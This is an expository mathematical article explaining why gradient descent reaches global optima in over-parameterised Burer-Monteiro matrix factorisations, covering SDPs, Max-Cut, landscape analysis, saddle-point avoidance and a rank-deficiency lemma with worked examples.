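# Why gradient descent can reach global optima in over-parameterised matrix factorisations: landscape analysis and the Burer-Monteiro method

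## What is a factorised matrix problem, and why is it not convex?

Many problems in statistics, engineering and machine learning require finding an unknown matrix, such as a table of correlations when only a few are known, or the layout of a sensor network from a few distances. Matrix factorisation is a standard way to solve them. It writes the unknown d-by-d matrix X as a product YYᵀ, where Y has d rows and k columns and Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, then adjusts the entries of Y step by step until the result stops improving. This shrinks the problem, often enormously, but makes it non-convex. Convexity normally guarantees that a step-by-step search ends at the best answer. Without it, the search still usually finds the best answer in practice, most reliably when Y has more columns than are needed to represent that answer.

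### Gradient descent and convexity

Gradient descent is the simplest search of this kind. To minimise a function f, it starts from some point z, computes the gradient ∇f(z) (the list of partial derivatives, which points in the direction in which f rises fastest) and moves a short way in the opposite direction:

z ← z − η∇f(z)

Here η is the step size. The move repeats until the gradient is close to zero, and a point where the gradient is exactly zero is called a critical point. Because the gradient describes f only near that point, a critical point need not be a global minimum, where f takes its lowest value anywhere. It can also be a local minimum, where f is lower than at nearby points but not lowest overall, a maximum, or a saddle, from which f rises in some directions and falls in others.

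Every critical point of a smooth convex function is a global minimum. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and a set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. The graph of a smooth convex function lies on or above each of its tangents, and the tangent at a critical point is horizontal, so the function is no lower anywhere else. There may be several global minima. In *From Symmetry to Geometry*, a survey of non-convex problems that turn out to be easy, Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020) point out that the global minima of a convex function form a convex set. So if two points are both optimal and their midpoint is not, the problem is not convex.

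### Semidefinite programs and Max-Cut

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. A symmetric matrix X is positive semidefinite, written X ⪰ 0, if uᵀXu ≥ 0 for every vector u, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalues. Any weighted average of positive semidefinite matrices also satisfies the inequality uᵀXu ≥ 0, so these matrices form a convex set.

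A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimises a linear function over part of that set. Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries of A and B. The program is then:

minimise ⟨C, X⟩ subject to ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = bᵢ for i = 1, …, m, and X ⪰ 0

The data are the cost matrix C, the constraint matrices Aᵢ and the numbers bᵢ. The cost is linear and the constraints define a convex set, so every local minimum is global.

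The best-known example comes from Max-Cut. Given a graph with d vertices and a weight wᵢⱼ on each edge, the task is to split the vertices into two groups so that the total weight of the edges between them is as large as possible. This problem is NP-hard. Let xᵢ be 1 or −1 according to the group of vertex i. The weight of the cut is then the sum over edges of wᵢⱼ(1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2. If X = xxᵀ, so that Xᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ, that sum is linear in X. The matrix X has ones on its diagonal, is positive semidefinite and has rank 1. Dropping the rank condition, which is the only non-convex one, leaves an SDP with m = d constraints, Xᵢᵢ = 1 for each vertex.

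In a triangle whose three edges each have weight 1, no split cuts more than two edges, so the maximum is 2. The SDP relaxation gives a slightly higher value, 2.25, at a matrix X of rank 2 whose off-diagonal entries are all −1/2. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson gave a randomised method for turning the SDP solution into a split. When the weights are non-negative, the expected weight of that split is at least 0.878 times the true maximum.

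Interior-point methods, which use second-derivative information to move through the interior of the feasible set, solve SDPs in polynomial time. In practice, they run out of memory and time once d passes a few thousand (Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira, 2018, *Deterministic guarantees for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of smooth semidefinite programs*). When the data have no structure to exploit, one iteration takes on the order of (m + d)md² operations (Waldspurger and Waters, 2019, *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization*). For Max-Cut that is of order d⁴, or around 10¹⁶ operations per iteration at d = 10,000. At moderate sizes, these solvers remain the usual choice for accurate answers (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *A Curvature-Aware Rank-Adaptive Distributed Augmented-Lagrangian Solver for Large-Scale SDPs*).

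### Replacing X by YYᵀ

Any matrix of the form YYᵀ is positive semidefinite, because uᵀYYᵀu is the squared length of Yᵀu and cannot be negative. Conversely, every positive semidefinite matrix of rank at most k equals YYᵀ for some Y with k columns. The constraint X ⪰ 0, which is the difficult one, can therefore simply go:

minimise ⟨C, YYᵀ⟩ subject to ⟨Aᵢ, YYᵀ⟩ = bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

Homer and Peinado had already done this for Max-Cut with a square factor, which removes the constraint but leaves d² unknowns. Burer and Monteiro (2003), in *A nonlinear programming algorithm for solving semidefinite programs via low-rank factorization*, made the factor rectangular, and the change of variables is now named after them. A symmetric X has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, while the d × k factor Y has dk. For d = 10,000 and k = 141 (the smallest k for which k(k + 1)/2 exceeds the number of Max-Cut constraints),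 this reduces the number of unknowns from about 50 million to 1.41 million.

In the Max-Cut case, let yᵢ be the i-th row of Y. Then Xᵢⱼ is the inner product of yᵢ and yⱼ, and Xᵢᵢ = 1 means that yᵢ has length one. Each vertex of the graph becomes a unit vector in k dimensions, and the optimisation pushes vectors joined by heavy edges to point away from each other. For the triangle, the optimum is three vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart. With k = 1 the only unit vectors are 1 and −1, so the problem is again the original NP-hard Max-Cut that the SDP had relaxed. The width of Y therefore affects how hard the problem is, as well as the size of the computation.

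The same substitution works outside SDPs. For any convex loss f(X) over positive semidefinite matrices, such as the squared distance from X to a data matrix, one can run gradient descent on f(YYᵀ). Training a one-hidden-layer network with quadratic activations is a problem of this type. The factor is over-parameterised when k exceeds r*, the rank of the optimal matrix.

### How the factor destroys convexity

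If Y is optimal and YYᵀ is not zero, then −Y is also optimal, because the minus signs cancel and X = YYᵀ is unchanged. The midpoint of Y and −Y is the zero matrix, which gives X = 0. This violates every constraint in Max-Cut and is usually a poor fit in a fitting problem. When the midpoint of two optimal points is not optimal, the problem fails the test above.

A one-variable example shows how factorising can make a convex problem non-convex. Suppose the target is the number 1 and the loss is (X − 1)² for X ≥ 0, which is convex. Substituting X = x² gives (x² − 1)², a W-shaped function with minima of height 0 at x = 1 and x = −1 and a local maximum of height 1 at x = 0. In the original variable, the slope at X = 0 is −2, so gradient descent started there moves towards 1. After the substitution, the chain rule multiplies that slope by 2x, which is zero at x = 0, so x = 0 becomes a critical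 point. This critical point is harmless because the second derivative there is −4, so gradient descent moves downhill after any small perturbation.

In general, the gradient of f(YYᵀ) with respect to Y is 2∇f(X)Y, where ∇f(X) is the gradient in the original matrix variable. It is zero at Y = 0 whatever f is. Any column of the gradient is also zero where the same column of Y is zero, so if the starting factor has a zero column, gradient steps never change that column and the algorithm in effect solves the problem with k − 1 columns. Burer and Monteiro ran into this problem and avoided it by starting from a matrix with no zero entries.

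The sign change is the smallest case of a much larger symmetry. Let Q be any k-by-k orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection with QQᵀ = I. Then

(YQ)(YQ)ᵀ = YQQᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ

so rotating the columns of Y among themselves changes neither the cost nor the constraints. The converse holds too. Burer and Monteiro (2005), in *Local Minima and Convergence in Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming*, proved that two factors of the same size give the same X only if one is a rotation or reflection of the other. For k = 2 and d = 1 the W becomes a surface, (x₁² + x₂² − 1)², whose minima fill a circle around a central hump; *From Symmetry to Geometry* uses the equivalent picture for a single complex number. For larger k the family is bigger. When the columns of Y are linearly independent, the rotated copies of Y form a set of dimension k(k − 1)/2, which is 9,870 for k = 141. An isolated minimum is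 impossible once k is at least 2, because some other factor of exactly equal cost lies arbitrarily close by.

A function can be symmetric and still convex. As Zhang and colleagues observe, ½‖z‖² is unchanged by every rotation and is convex, with its only minimiser at the origin. Symmetry leads to non-convexity when the minimisers lie away from the origin and the symmetry spreads them around it.

The difficulty can also be attributed to the limit on rank. Burer and Monteiro showed in 2005 that Y is a local minimum of the factorised SDP exactly when X = YYᵀ is a local minimum of the SDP with the added condition that X has rank at most k. The factorisation therefore creates no bad local minima beyond those the rank limit creates. That limit is generally not a convex constraint, since the average of two different rank-1 matrices generally has rank 2. When k = d, however, the limit excludes nothing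 and the problem in X is the convex SDP, so every local minimum of the factorised problem is global even though that problem is not convex. This leaves open the cases where k is smaller than d.

### Weight decay on the factor

One more identity connects the two descriptions. The squared norm ‖Y‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries of Y. The i-th diagonal entry of YYᵀ is the sum of squares along the i-th row, and the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so

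‖Y‖² = trace(YYᵀ) = trace(X)

Machine-learning practitioners routinely add a penalty λ‖Y‖² to a loss, with λ a small positive number. This is called weight decay because it shrinks the weights slightly at each gradient step. In terms of X the penalty is λ trace(X), which is linear, so if f(X) is convex, f(X) + λ trace(X) is too.

The penalty also favours low rank. The trace of X is the sum of its eigenvalues, none of which is negative, and a penalty proportional to each eigenvalue can push small ones to zero. In the one-variable example, the penalised loss (X − 1)² + λX has its minimum at X = 1 − λ/2 when λ < 2 and at X = 0 when λ ≥ 2. Weight decay has no effect on the Max-Cut SDP, however, because every feasible X has trace d. In 2005, Burer and Monteiro used the identity tr(X) = ‖Y‖² to keep the iterates of their algorithm bounded, since an upper bound on the trace of X is also an upper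 bound on ‖Y‖².

### What Burer and Monteiro found

The outer loop of the 2003 algorithm, the augmented Lagrangian method, moves the constraints into the objective as a penalty for violating them and a term with one adjustable multiplier per constraint. The inner loop minimises that objective over Y with a limited-memory quasi-Newton method, a relative of gradient descent that estimates curvature from the last few gradients. Max-Cut does not need the outer loop, because rescaling each row of Y to length one satisfies the constraints. Burer and Monteiro set the number of columns using a theorem of Barvinok and Pataki that guarantees an optimal X of fairly low rank. For Max-Cut they began with a fifth of that number and widened Y in stages, stopping when a wider factor no longer improved the objective.

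Burer and Monteiro tested their method on 25 Max-Cut graphs against the spectral bundle method, then a leading approach for large SDPs. On the largest graph, with 20,000 vertices and 40,000 edges, their method took a little over eight minutes and the spectral bundle method took about 68 hours. Their method was not always faster (on one 3,000-vertex graph it took 17 seconds against 0.3), and the timings are dated because they come from a 300 MHz processor. The spectral bundle method works on the dual problem, so its values are lower bounds on the SDP's minimum, while Burer and Monteiro's factors satisfy the Max-Cut constraints and give upper bounds. The two bounds agreed to within one part in ten thousand on all 25 graphs, so the search never stopped at a local minimum noticeably worse than the global one, though such minima may have existed.

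Two years later, Burer and Monteiro wrote that the optimum was "always achieved experimentally", and acknowledged that they had no proof that their algorithm converged. They proved convergence for a variant with a small extra term in the objective, but the proof assumes that the inner loop finds a true local minimum at every stage, and they left the extra term out of their experiments.

The approach has since been used on much larger problems. Aguirre, Monteiro and Sujanani (2026), in *A Low-Rank Augmented Lagrangian Frank-Wolfe-Based Method for SDPs…*, write that many successful SDP algorithms are based on the factorisation. Their own solver handles a matrix with about 8.4 million rows in about 44 seconds on one graphics processor. Storing half the entries of that symmetric matrix at double precision would take about 280 terabytes, but the solution they found has rank 2. The problem comes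 from a highly structured family of graphs, so the result is weak evidence about typical SDPs of that size. Another factorisation-based solver, cuLoRADS, has solved certain SDPs with 170 million rows within minutes, according to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025).

Li and colleagues still warn that the factorised subproblems inside such solvers may have spurious local minima, meaning ones that are not global. In 2005 Burer and Monteiro concluded that these could be ruled out by using roughly as many columns as the square root of twice the number of constraints, except that non-global minima might remain on faces (flat pieces) of the feasible set where the cost is constant. Boumal and colleagues remark that it is hard to judge how mild this exception is, since the feasible set of an SDP can have a continuum of faces. Burer and Monteiro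 did not investigate whether such minima occur or would trap an algorithm.

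## What must a loss landscape look like for gradient descent to reach a global minimum?

Burer and Monteiro's algorithm repeatedly reached the global optimum, though nothing in it guarantees that it won't stop somewhere worse. The explanation must come from the landscape, meaning the shape of the loss as a function of the entries of Y. Gradient descent depends only on the slope at its current position, so whether it reaches a global minimum depends on where the slope is zero and how the surface curves there.

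### Critical points and curvature

The second derivatives of f often distinguish a minimum from a saddle. They form the Hessian ∇²f(z), a symmetric matrix whose entry (i, j) is the derivative of f with respect to zᵢ and then zⱼ. For a unit vector u, uᵀ∇²f(z)u is the curvature of f at z in the direction u. Moving a short distance t along u from a critical point changes f by roughly ½t² times that curvature, so if the curvature is negative, f decreases along both u and −u.

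A critical point (some papers say "first-order critical point") is a second-order critical point if the Hessian there has no negative eigenvalue, meaning that no direction has negative curvature. Every local minimum is a second-order critical point, because moving along a direction of negative curvature would lower the loss. But a second-order critical point need not be a local minimum. For example, x³ has zero first and second derivatives at x = 0 but takes lower values for x < 0.

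A strict saddle is a critical point with at least one direction of negative curvature. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017), like most of this literature, also uses the term for local maxima with negative curvature. This is harmless because a minimisation method should avoid both. Under this definition, every critical point is either a second-order critical point or a strict saddle.

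Like a local minimum, a second-order critical point is spurious if it is not a global minimum. A landscape is benign if all its local minima are global and all its other critical points are strict saddles. These are separate conditions, and neither implies the other:

- The function 3x⁴ − 4x³ has derivative 12x²(x − 1). Its only local minimum is the global one at x = 1, with value −1. At x = 0, however, it has a critical point with zero second derivative, and gradient descent with a small step converges to 0 from every start between −1 and 0. There is no spurious local minimum, and a whole interval of starts still fails.
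- The tilted W-shape (x² − 1)² + x/2 has one local maximum, which is a strict saddle. Its left valley goes down to about −0.51 and its right valley only to about 0.48, so a start on the right usually ends in a spurious local minimum.

Papers can use "no spurious local minima" to mean a stronger condition than the phrase literally describes. In *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization*, Zhang (2022) uses it to mean, formally, that every second-order critical point is a global minimum. This is the same as a benign landscape, which is the condition gradient descent needs.

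Losses built from a product of two matrices often have only strict saddles. With three or more factors, some saddles may not be strict, according to *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021). For example, (xyz − 1)² has a non-strict saddle at the origin, where all its second derivatives vanish.

### A worked example

Let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and approximate it with a single column y in the plane:

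f(y) = ¼‖yyᵀ − M‖²

The gradient is (yyᵀ − M)y = ‖y‖²y − My. It is zero when y = 0 or when My = ‖y‖²y, meaning y is an eigenvector of M whose squared length equals its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of M lie along the coordinate directions e₁ (eigenvalue 2) and e₂ (eigenvalue 1), so the five critical points are 0, ±√2e₁ and ±e₂. The Hessian is ‖y‖²I + 2yyᵀ − M, where I is the identity matrix.

| Critical point | Loss | Hessian | Type |
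|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/4 | diag(−2, −1) | local maximum (a strict saddle by the definition above) |
| ±e₂ | 1 | diag(−1, 2) | strict saddle |
| ±√2·e₁ | 1/4 | diag(4, 1) | global minimum |

At e₂ the single column reproduces the smaller eigenvalue of M and misses the larger one. Moving sideways to (t, 1) gives a loss of 1 − t²/2 + t⁴/4, which falls as t moves away from 0, while moving along e₂ itself raises the loss. The landscape is benign, with two minima that differ only in sign. The minimum loss is 1/4 rather than 0 because yyᵀ has rank 1 and M has rank 2. A second column would allow a loss of 0, and the next section covers its other effects.

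### Why a random start avoids strict saddles

Write y = (a, b) and s = a² + b². One gradient step of size η gives

a ← a(1 + η(2 − s)), b ← b(1 + η(1 − s))

If a is 0, it stays 0, and b goes to 1 or −1, so gradient descent ends at the saddle. If a is not 0, each step near the saddle, where s is close to 1, multiplies a by about 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a deviation of one millionth grows to order one in about 145 steps, and gradient descent moves off to a minimum. At this step size, gradient descent started in the disc s ≤ 3 never leaves it, and it reaches a minimum from every starting point in the disc except those on the vertical axis. The axis has zero area, so a starting point drawn from any probability density over the disc lies on it with probability zero.

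*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves that gradient descent from a random starting point has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle. The result holds when the step size is fixed and below 1/L, and f is twice continuously differentiable with an L-Lipschitz gradient, meaning that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(z)‖ ≤ L‖x − z‖ for all x and z.

The local half of the proof considers gradient descent near the saddle, where a step acts on small deviations from it almost like multiplication by I − η∇²f. This stretches deviations along any direction of curvature −c by a factor of 1 + ηc. The stable manifold theorem, a standard result about dynamical systems, then implies that the points that stay near the saddle forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and so with zero volume. In the example, this surface is the vertical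 axis.

The global half of the proof traces gradient steps backwards from that surface. A distant start can converge to the saddle only if it lands on the surface after finitely many steps. When the step size is below 1/L, the gradient step is one-to-one with a smooth inverse. Smooth maps send sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume, so the starts that reach the surface after any given number of steps have zero volume. The failing starts therefore lie in a countable union of zero-volume sets, which also has zero volume.

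This argument handles one saddle at a time, so it extends only to countably many. A factor with several columns can have uncountably many, since rotating a saddle Y ≠ 0 gives a continuum of others. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, removed the restriction by applying the local theorem to a whole neighbourhood of each saddle and covering all the saddles with countably many of these neighbourhoods.

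On a benign landscape, if gradient descent from a random start converges, it converges to a global minimum with probability one. The strictness condition can sometimes be weakened, but it cannot simply be dropped. Lee and colleagues point out that testing whether a point is a local minimum can be NP-hard when the Hessian is highly degenerate, even for polynomials of degree four, which is the degree of the loss in the example. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) identifies a class of non-strict saddles for which the set of starting points that converge to them still has zero volume. No such result can cover every non-strict saddle, because gradient descent on 3x⁴ − 4x³ fails from a whole interval of starting points.

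### How long the escape takes

The theorem gives no upper bound on the number of steps. Chi, Lu and Chen (2018) warn in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* that "almost-sure convergence does not imply fast convergence". In the example, halving the initial deviation from the vertical axis adds only about seven steps, but the delay can compound when the route to a minimum passes several saddles.

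*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a loss on which gradient descent is this slow. Near the first saddle the loss is −γx₁² + βx₂², with β > γ > 0. The only way out is along x₁, which is multiplied by 1 + 2ηγ at each step of size η, while x₂ is multiplied by 1 − 2ηβ and shrinks. Gradient descent then reaches a second saddle, where the way out is along x₂. By then x₂ is tiny, and it grows back by a factor of only 1 + 2ηγ per step. If gradient descent leaves the first saddle at step T, it therefore leaves the second no earlier than step T(β + γ)/γ.

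Du and colleagues chained p such saddles together in p variables and joined the pieces smoothly. They set β = e and γ = 1, so each saddle multiplies the elapsed time by at least 3.7, and by the tenth saddle the total is at least 136,000 times what the first one took. From a uniformly random start in the cube [−1, 1]ᵖ, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in p to get near a local minimum, even though the loss is smooth and its constants grow only polynomially with p. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, gives a function of two variables with exponentially slow escape, so high dimension is not essential.

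Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) proved in *Escaping From Saddle Points* that gradient descent gets close to a local minimum in polynomially many steps if it adds a random vector to every step. They assumed a quantitative form of the strict saddle property, in which every point has a sizeable gradient, has a clearly negative Hessian eigenvalue, or lies in a bowl-shaped region around a local minimum. The bowl condition fails when the factor has two or more columns, because rotating the factor at a nonzero minimum leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in that direction.

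*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves its main theorem without assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped around its minima, and its algorithm uses less noise. The algorithm runs ordinary gradient descent until the gradient is small, makes one random jump within a small ball, then continues. If the loss has not dropped enough after a set number of steps, it returns the point from before the jump. This point is an approximate second-order critical point, with gradient at most ε in length and no Hessian eigenvalue below −√(ρε), where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. The number of steps is of order L(f(z₀) − f*)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where z₀ is the start and f* the minimum. Plain gradient descent has the same bound for making the gradient small, without the eigenvalue condition. The bound depends on the number of variables only through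 a logarithm, whereas the earlier bound of Ge and colleagues grew at least as the fourth power of that number.

In the proof, the points from which gradient descent gets stuck form a thin band around the surface of zero volume, so a jump rarely lands among them. In the example, a disc of radius 0.01 around the saddle e₂ has only about one point in 8,000 within a millionth of the vertical axis. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis to stochastic gradient descent with added noise. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a sample of the data, but Lee and colleagues caution that the randomness of sampling alone often does not vary enough in every direction to replace the added noise.

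An approximate second-order critical point is useful only if its loss is nearly optimal. Zhang proved that, for any target accuracy, there is an ε > 0 small enough that every ε-approximate second-order critical point achieves it. This holds when f(Y) = φ(YYᵀ), φ is smooth and strongly convex (its curvature lies between two positive constants), and every exact second-order critical point is a global minimum. The result gives no lower bound on ε, so, as Zhang says, it guarantees finite time but not necessarily reasonable time.

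Du and colleagues did not claim that real factorisation problems contain such chains, and they cite work by Jain and others in which gradient descent computes matrix square roots efficiently from a random start. The one-column example suggests why. Each step multiplies the ratio a/b by (1 + η(2 − s))/(1 + η(1 − s)), which is greater than 1 throughout the disc s ≤ 3. The coordinate needed for escape, a, therefore always grows relative to b, and the shrink-and-regrow pattern cannot occur. If a starts 100 times smaller than b, it overtakes b within 53 steps at η = 0.1. The process closely resembles power iteration, which finds the leading eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by that matrix. The analysis is more complicated with several columns, and a later section covers how fast the loss then approaches its minimum.

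### Quartic losses and runaway iterates

A factorised squared loss has degree four in Y, so its Hessian grows with the square of Y and its gradient has no global Lipschitz constant. The theorem of Lee and colleagues assumes such a constant, so it does not apply directly. Their two-variable example, ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², also violates this assumption.

In the worked example with η = 0.1, gradient descent started at (5, 0) diverges, with first coordinates of −6.5, 19.7 and −737 after the first three steps. This is consistent with the saddle-avoidance theorems, which only rule out convergence to a saddle.

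One remedy is to find a region that gradient steps never leave. In the disc s ≤ 3, no curvature exceeds 8 in size, and the step size of 0.1 is below 1/8. Panageas and Piliouras proved that saddle avoidance holds inside such a region even if the gradient is not Lipschitz outside it. Each problem needs its own region, and finding one is harder for a loss such as ‖UVᵀ − M‖², which has two different factors. Multiplying U by 1,000 and dividing V by 1,000 leaves this loss unchanged, so a bound on the loss does not bound the factors.

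Josz (2023), in *Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures*, closed this gap for a broad class of functions that includes all polynomials. Gradient flow is the continuous path that gradient descent follows as the step size shrinks to zero. If every such path stays bounded, then for any bounded set of starting points there is a step size below which the iterates of gradient descent also stay bounded and converge to a critical point. If all saddles are also strict, almost every starting point in the set leads to a local minimum.

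Gradient flow on ‖UVᵀ − M‖² stays bounded. Along the flow, UᵀU and VᵀV change at the same rate, so their difference is constant. When U and V are single numbers u and v, this means u² − v² is constant, and uv stays bounded because the loss never rises. The identity u⁴ + v⁴ = (u² − v²)² + 2u²v² then shows that u and v stay bounded too. The saddles of this loss are strict and its local minima are all global, so gradient descent with a small enough constant step size reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

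*Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Muşat and Boumal, 2025) removes the Lipschitz condition from the saddle-avoidance theorem. It shows that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for any twice continuously differentiable f and almost every step size, however large. The backwards half of the earlier proof fails only if a gradient step can map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, which requires the determinant of I − η∇²f(x) to be zero on a region of positive volume. For each fixed x, the determinant is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so it is zero for only finitely many step sizes. Therefore, for almost every η, the set of points x where the determinant is zero has zero volume.

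A guarantee that gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point cannot cover every step size. Muşat and Boumal construct a smooth function that equals ½(x₁² − x₂²) near the origin and ½(x₁² + x₂²) at distances beyond 2. With step size η = 1, a single step sends every point beyond distance 2 to the origin, which is a strict saddle.

A suitable step size does not guarantee that the iterates converge. Muşat and Boumal's other result addresses this with a line search, which shortens each step until the loss drops by enough. Their version differs from the standard one only in that it stops the step size from growing back where the gradient is small. If f is a polynomial, the iterates either diverge to infinity or converge to a single point. For almost every initial step size and almost every starting point, any such limit is a second-order critical point. For ¼‖YYᵀ − M‖²,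 the iterates stay bounded because the loss never increases and it tends to infinity as ‖Y‖ does. When a loss of this form is benign, the method therefore converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point, without requiring an estimate of a Lipschitz constant.

Step sizes that shrink towards zero needed a different argument, because the update then approaches the identity map and the stretching near a saddle fades. Until recently, the proof covered only isolated saddles, and most saddles are not isolated when the factor has several columns. Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, proved avoidance of saddles that come in continuous families, again without assuming a Lipschitz gradient.

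Proofs for other training methods can still depend on assuming that the factors stay bounded. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, study an idealised version of the Muon optimiser, which rescales each factor's gradient to make its nonzero singular values nearly equal. For a two-factor squared loss, they prove that runs that converge reach a global minimum from almost every starting point, provided the factors stay bounded. They don't need this assumption when they add weight decay.

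Max-Cut is simpler in this respect because every row of Y has length one, so the iterates stay bounded. The line-search theorem of Muşat and Boumal also holds on products of spheres, with the same row rescaling that Burer and Monteiro used. The method therefore converges from almost every starting point to a second-order critical point of the factorised Max-Cut problem. Whether that point is also a global minimum depends on the number of columns in Y.

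## Why does a spare column make a second-order critical point globally optimal?

The saddle-avoidance theorems show at most that gradient descent reaches a second-order critical point. If the columns of Y are linearly dependent at that point, meaning Y has more columns than it needs to represent the current X, the point is also a global minimum. The proof takes a few lines and works for any convex function of X, with or without linear constraints. It also leads to an algorithm that checks whether Y has enough columns and adds more if not.

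### The lemma and its proof

Let φ be a convex, twice differentiable function of a symmetric matrix, and let f(Y) = φ(X), where X = YYᵀ and Y has d rows and k columns. The factor Y is rank-deficient if its rank is below k, which means Yw = 0 for some unit vector w with k entries.

**Lemma.** If Y is a rank-deficient second-order critical point of f, then X minimises φ over all positive semidefinite matrices, so Y is a global minimum of f.

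The gradient of f is 2∇φ(X)Y, so at a critical point ∇φ(X)Y = 0. Multiplying on the right by Yᵀ gives ∇φ(X)X = 0, and hence ⟨∇φ(X), X⟩ = 0.

*The curvature.* Take any vector u with d entries and move from Y along the d-by-k matrix uwᵀ. Because Yw = 0, the terms of order t vanish:

(Y + t·uwᵀ)(Y + t·uwᵀ)ᵀ = X + t(Yw)uᵀ + t·u(Yw)ᵀ + t²uuᵀ = X + t²uuᵀ

Along this line, f equals φ(X + t²uuᵀ) = φ(X) + t²uᵀ∇φ(X)u + O(t⁴), so its second derivative at t = 0 is 2uᵀ∇φ(X)u. At a second-order critical point this is nonnegative for every u, so ∇φ(X) is positive semidefinite.

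*Convexity.* Let X′ = ZZᵀ be any positive semidefinite matrix, and let z₁, z₂, … be the columns of Z. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so

φ(X′) ≥ φ(X) + ⟨∇φ(X), X′⟩ − ⟨∇φ(X), X⟩

The last term is zero by the gradient step. The middle term is the sum of zⱼᵀ∇φ(X)zⱼ over the columns of Z, and none of these is negative. So φ(X′) ≥ φ(X), which proves the lemma.

Only the last step uses convexity. For non-convex φ, the first two steps still show that X satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum over the positive semidefinite matrices. *A Riemannian low-rank method for optimization over semidefinite matrices with block-diagonal constraints* (Boumal, 2015) proves this for a family of constrained problems that includes Max-Cut.

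The proof does not use r*, the rank of the optimal matrix. But if a second-order critical point is rank-deficient, the lemma implies that its X is an optimal matrix of rank below k. So no such point exists when k is no larger than the lowest rank of any optimal matrix.

### What the spare column does

Suppose φ would fall if X gained a component uuᵀ, where u lies outside the span of Y's columns. Without a spare column, the only way to add this component is to change an existing column y to y + tu. This also adds the cross terms t(yuᵀ + uyᵀ), which can raise φ by more than the new component lowers it, so gradient descent can stop at a point that is not optimal in X. Changing a spare zero column to tu adds only t²uuᵀ and leaves the rest of X unchanged.

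A step of length t in Y produces a change of size t² in X, so a downward slope of φ in the direction uuᵀ appears as negative curvature in f. The second-order condition on Y therefore implies the first-order condition on X, which guarantees a global minimum when φ is convex.

A rank-deficient factor Y may have no zero column, but some rotation of its columns produces one without changing X. For example, if Y = [y, y], then w = (1, −1)/√2 satisfies Yw = 0. Moving along uwᵀ adds tu/√2 to the first column and subtracts it from the second. The cross terms cancel, and X changes from 2yyᵀ to 2yyᵀ + t²uuᵀ.

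A column that is exactly zero stays zero under gradient descent, so escaping such a point requires a random start or a small perturbation. Once the column is nonzero, if u is an eigenvector of ∇φ(X) with eigenvalue −λ < 0, the column's component along u grows by a factor of about 1 + 2ηλ per step of size η.

### The worked example with two columns

The one-column example in the previous section had f(y) = ¼‖yyᵀ − M‖² with M = diag(2, 1), so φ(X) = ¼‖X − M‖² and ∇φ(X) = ½(X − M). Now give Y two columns. At a critical point (X − M)Y = 0, so X² = MX. Since X² is symmetric, X commutes with M and is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is either 0 or the matching entry of M. That leaves four possible matrices:

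| X | Loss | ∇φ(X) | Lowest curvature, one column | Lowest curvature, two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/4 | diag(−1, −1/2) | −2 | −2 |
| diag(0, 1) | 1 | diag(−1, 0) | −1 | −2 |
| diag(2, 0) | 1/4 | diag(0, −1/2) | 1 | −1 |
| M | 0 | 0 | out of reach (rank 2) | 0 |

With one column, diag(2, 0) is the lowest-loss matrix available, so √2·e₁ is a global minimum. With two columns, [√2·e₁, 0] is a strict saddle. Moving to [√2·e₁, t·e₂] gives X = diag(2, t²) and a loss of ¼(1 − t²)², which falls from 1/4 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1.

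The point e₂ was already a saddle with one column, and the spare column doubles its downward curvature. Changing the existing column to (t, 1) gave a loss of 1 − t²/2 + t⁴/4. Filling the empty column instead, to get [e₂, t·e₁], gives 1 − t² + t⁴/4. The difference of t²/2 comes from the two off-diagonal entries of size t that appear in X when the existing column changes.

### Factors at least as wide as the matrix

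If k > d, Y has more columns than rows, so it is always rank-deficient and the lemma applies to every second-order critical point. If k = d and Y is rank-deficient, the lemma applies again. If k = d and Y is invertible, ∇φ(X)Y = 0 implies ∇φ(X) = 0, so X minimises φ over all symmetric matrices, not just the positive semidefinite ones. So for any convex φ and any k ≥ d, every second-order critical point is a global minimum.

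The first section proved global optimality only for local minima and only when k = d. Factors this wide don't reduce the number of variables. At d = 10,000, a square factor has 100 million entries, about twice the number of independent entries in a symmetric X.

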